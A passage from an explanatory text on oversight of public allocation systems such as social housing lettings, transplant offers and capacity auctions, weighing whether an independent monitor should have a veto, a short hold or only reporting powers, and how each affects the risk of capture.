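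Even with a good complaints system, people with time, confidence and help with paperwork will complain more than others. The monitor should therefore keep checking random cases to protect applicants who never complain. Complaints about individual lettings also can't stop lawful capture. People who lose out under a new points rule would need a separate right to challenge the rule itself, for example by showing that it conflicts with the law that created the housing programme.

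### Whether to give the monitor a veto

A monitor that can only report violations may be unable to stop one it sees happening. Nobody can reassign a transplanted kidney to the person who should have received it, and evicting a family from a wrongly allocated flat would cause new harm. A monitor that could block decisions could prevent such losses.

A veto would also delay proper decisions. In the earlier example of nine residuals among 100 lettings, two appeared only because staff corrected data afterwards, so a live check would have flagged seven. A veto on all seven would have stopped one to three violations but held up four to six proper lettings, including three genuine emergencies.

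A veto would also make the monitor more valuable to capture. A monitor that only reports can take money to keep quiet about violations. With a veto, it could also demand payment to approve a proper letting, or accept money from someone who wants to block another applicant. A council that wanted to favour a company could do a lot for it by choosing the person who approves all 1,200 lettings each year. The monitor would also become part of the allocation system, so someone else would have to check its decisions.

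A short hold keeps much of the benefit and leaves the monitor with less influence to sell. The monitor could pause a letting for two working days if it published its reasons, and the letting would then go ahead unless a separate panel confirmed the objection. Listed emergencies would be exempt, but their files would be checked the next day. The panel should publish how often it rejects the monitor's objections, since a high rate could indicate poor work by the monitor or an attempt to obstruct particular applicants.

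A hold makes most sense when a wrong decision is hard to reverse and the delay would do little harm. It suits ordinary housing lettings, because moving a family out is hard and a two-day delay rarely matters. It could also suit school placements, if the authority calculates them well before term starts. A two-day hold on a kidney offer would probably waste the organ, so transplant monitors must rely on fast checks and later enforcement. In an electricity capacity auction, a pause before the results become final could avoid years of litigation over refunds, but only if the monitor has recomputed the operator's figures in time.

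A veto over changes to the rules is harder to defend. It might stop a clause written for one employer, but it would also let an unelected monitor block a policy that voters had chosen. Groups that benefit from the current rules could then preserve those rules by capturing only the monitor. The monitor could instead have the right to delay a vote on a change once, for perhaps 30 days, while it publishes who would gain and who would lose.
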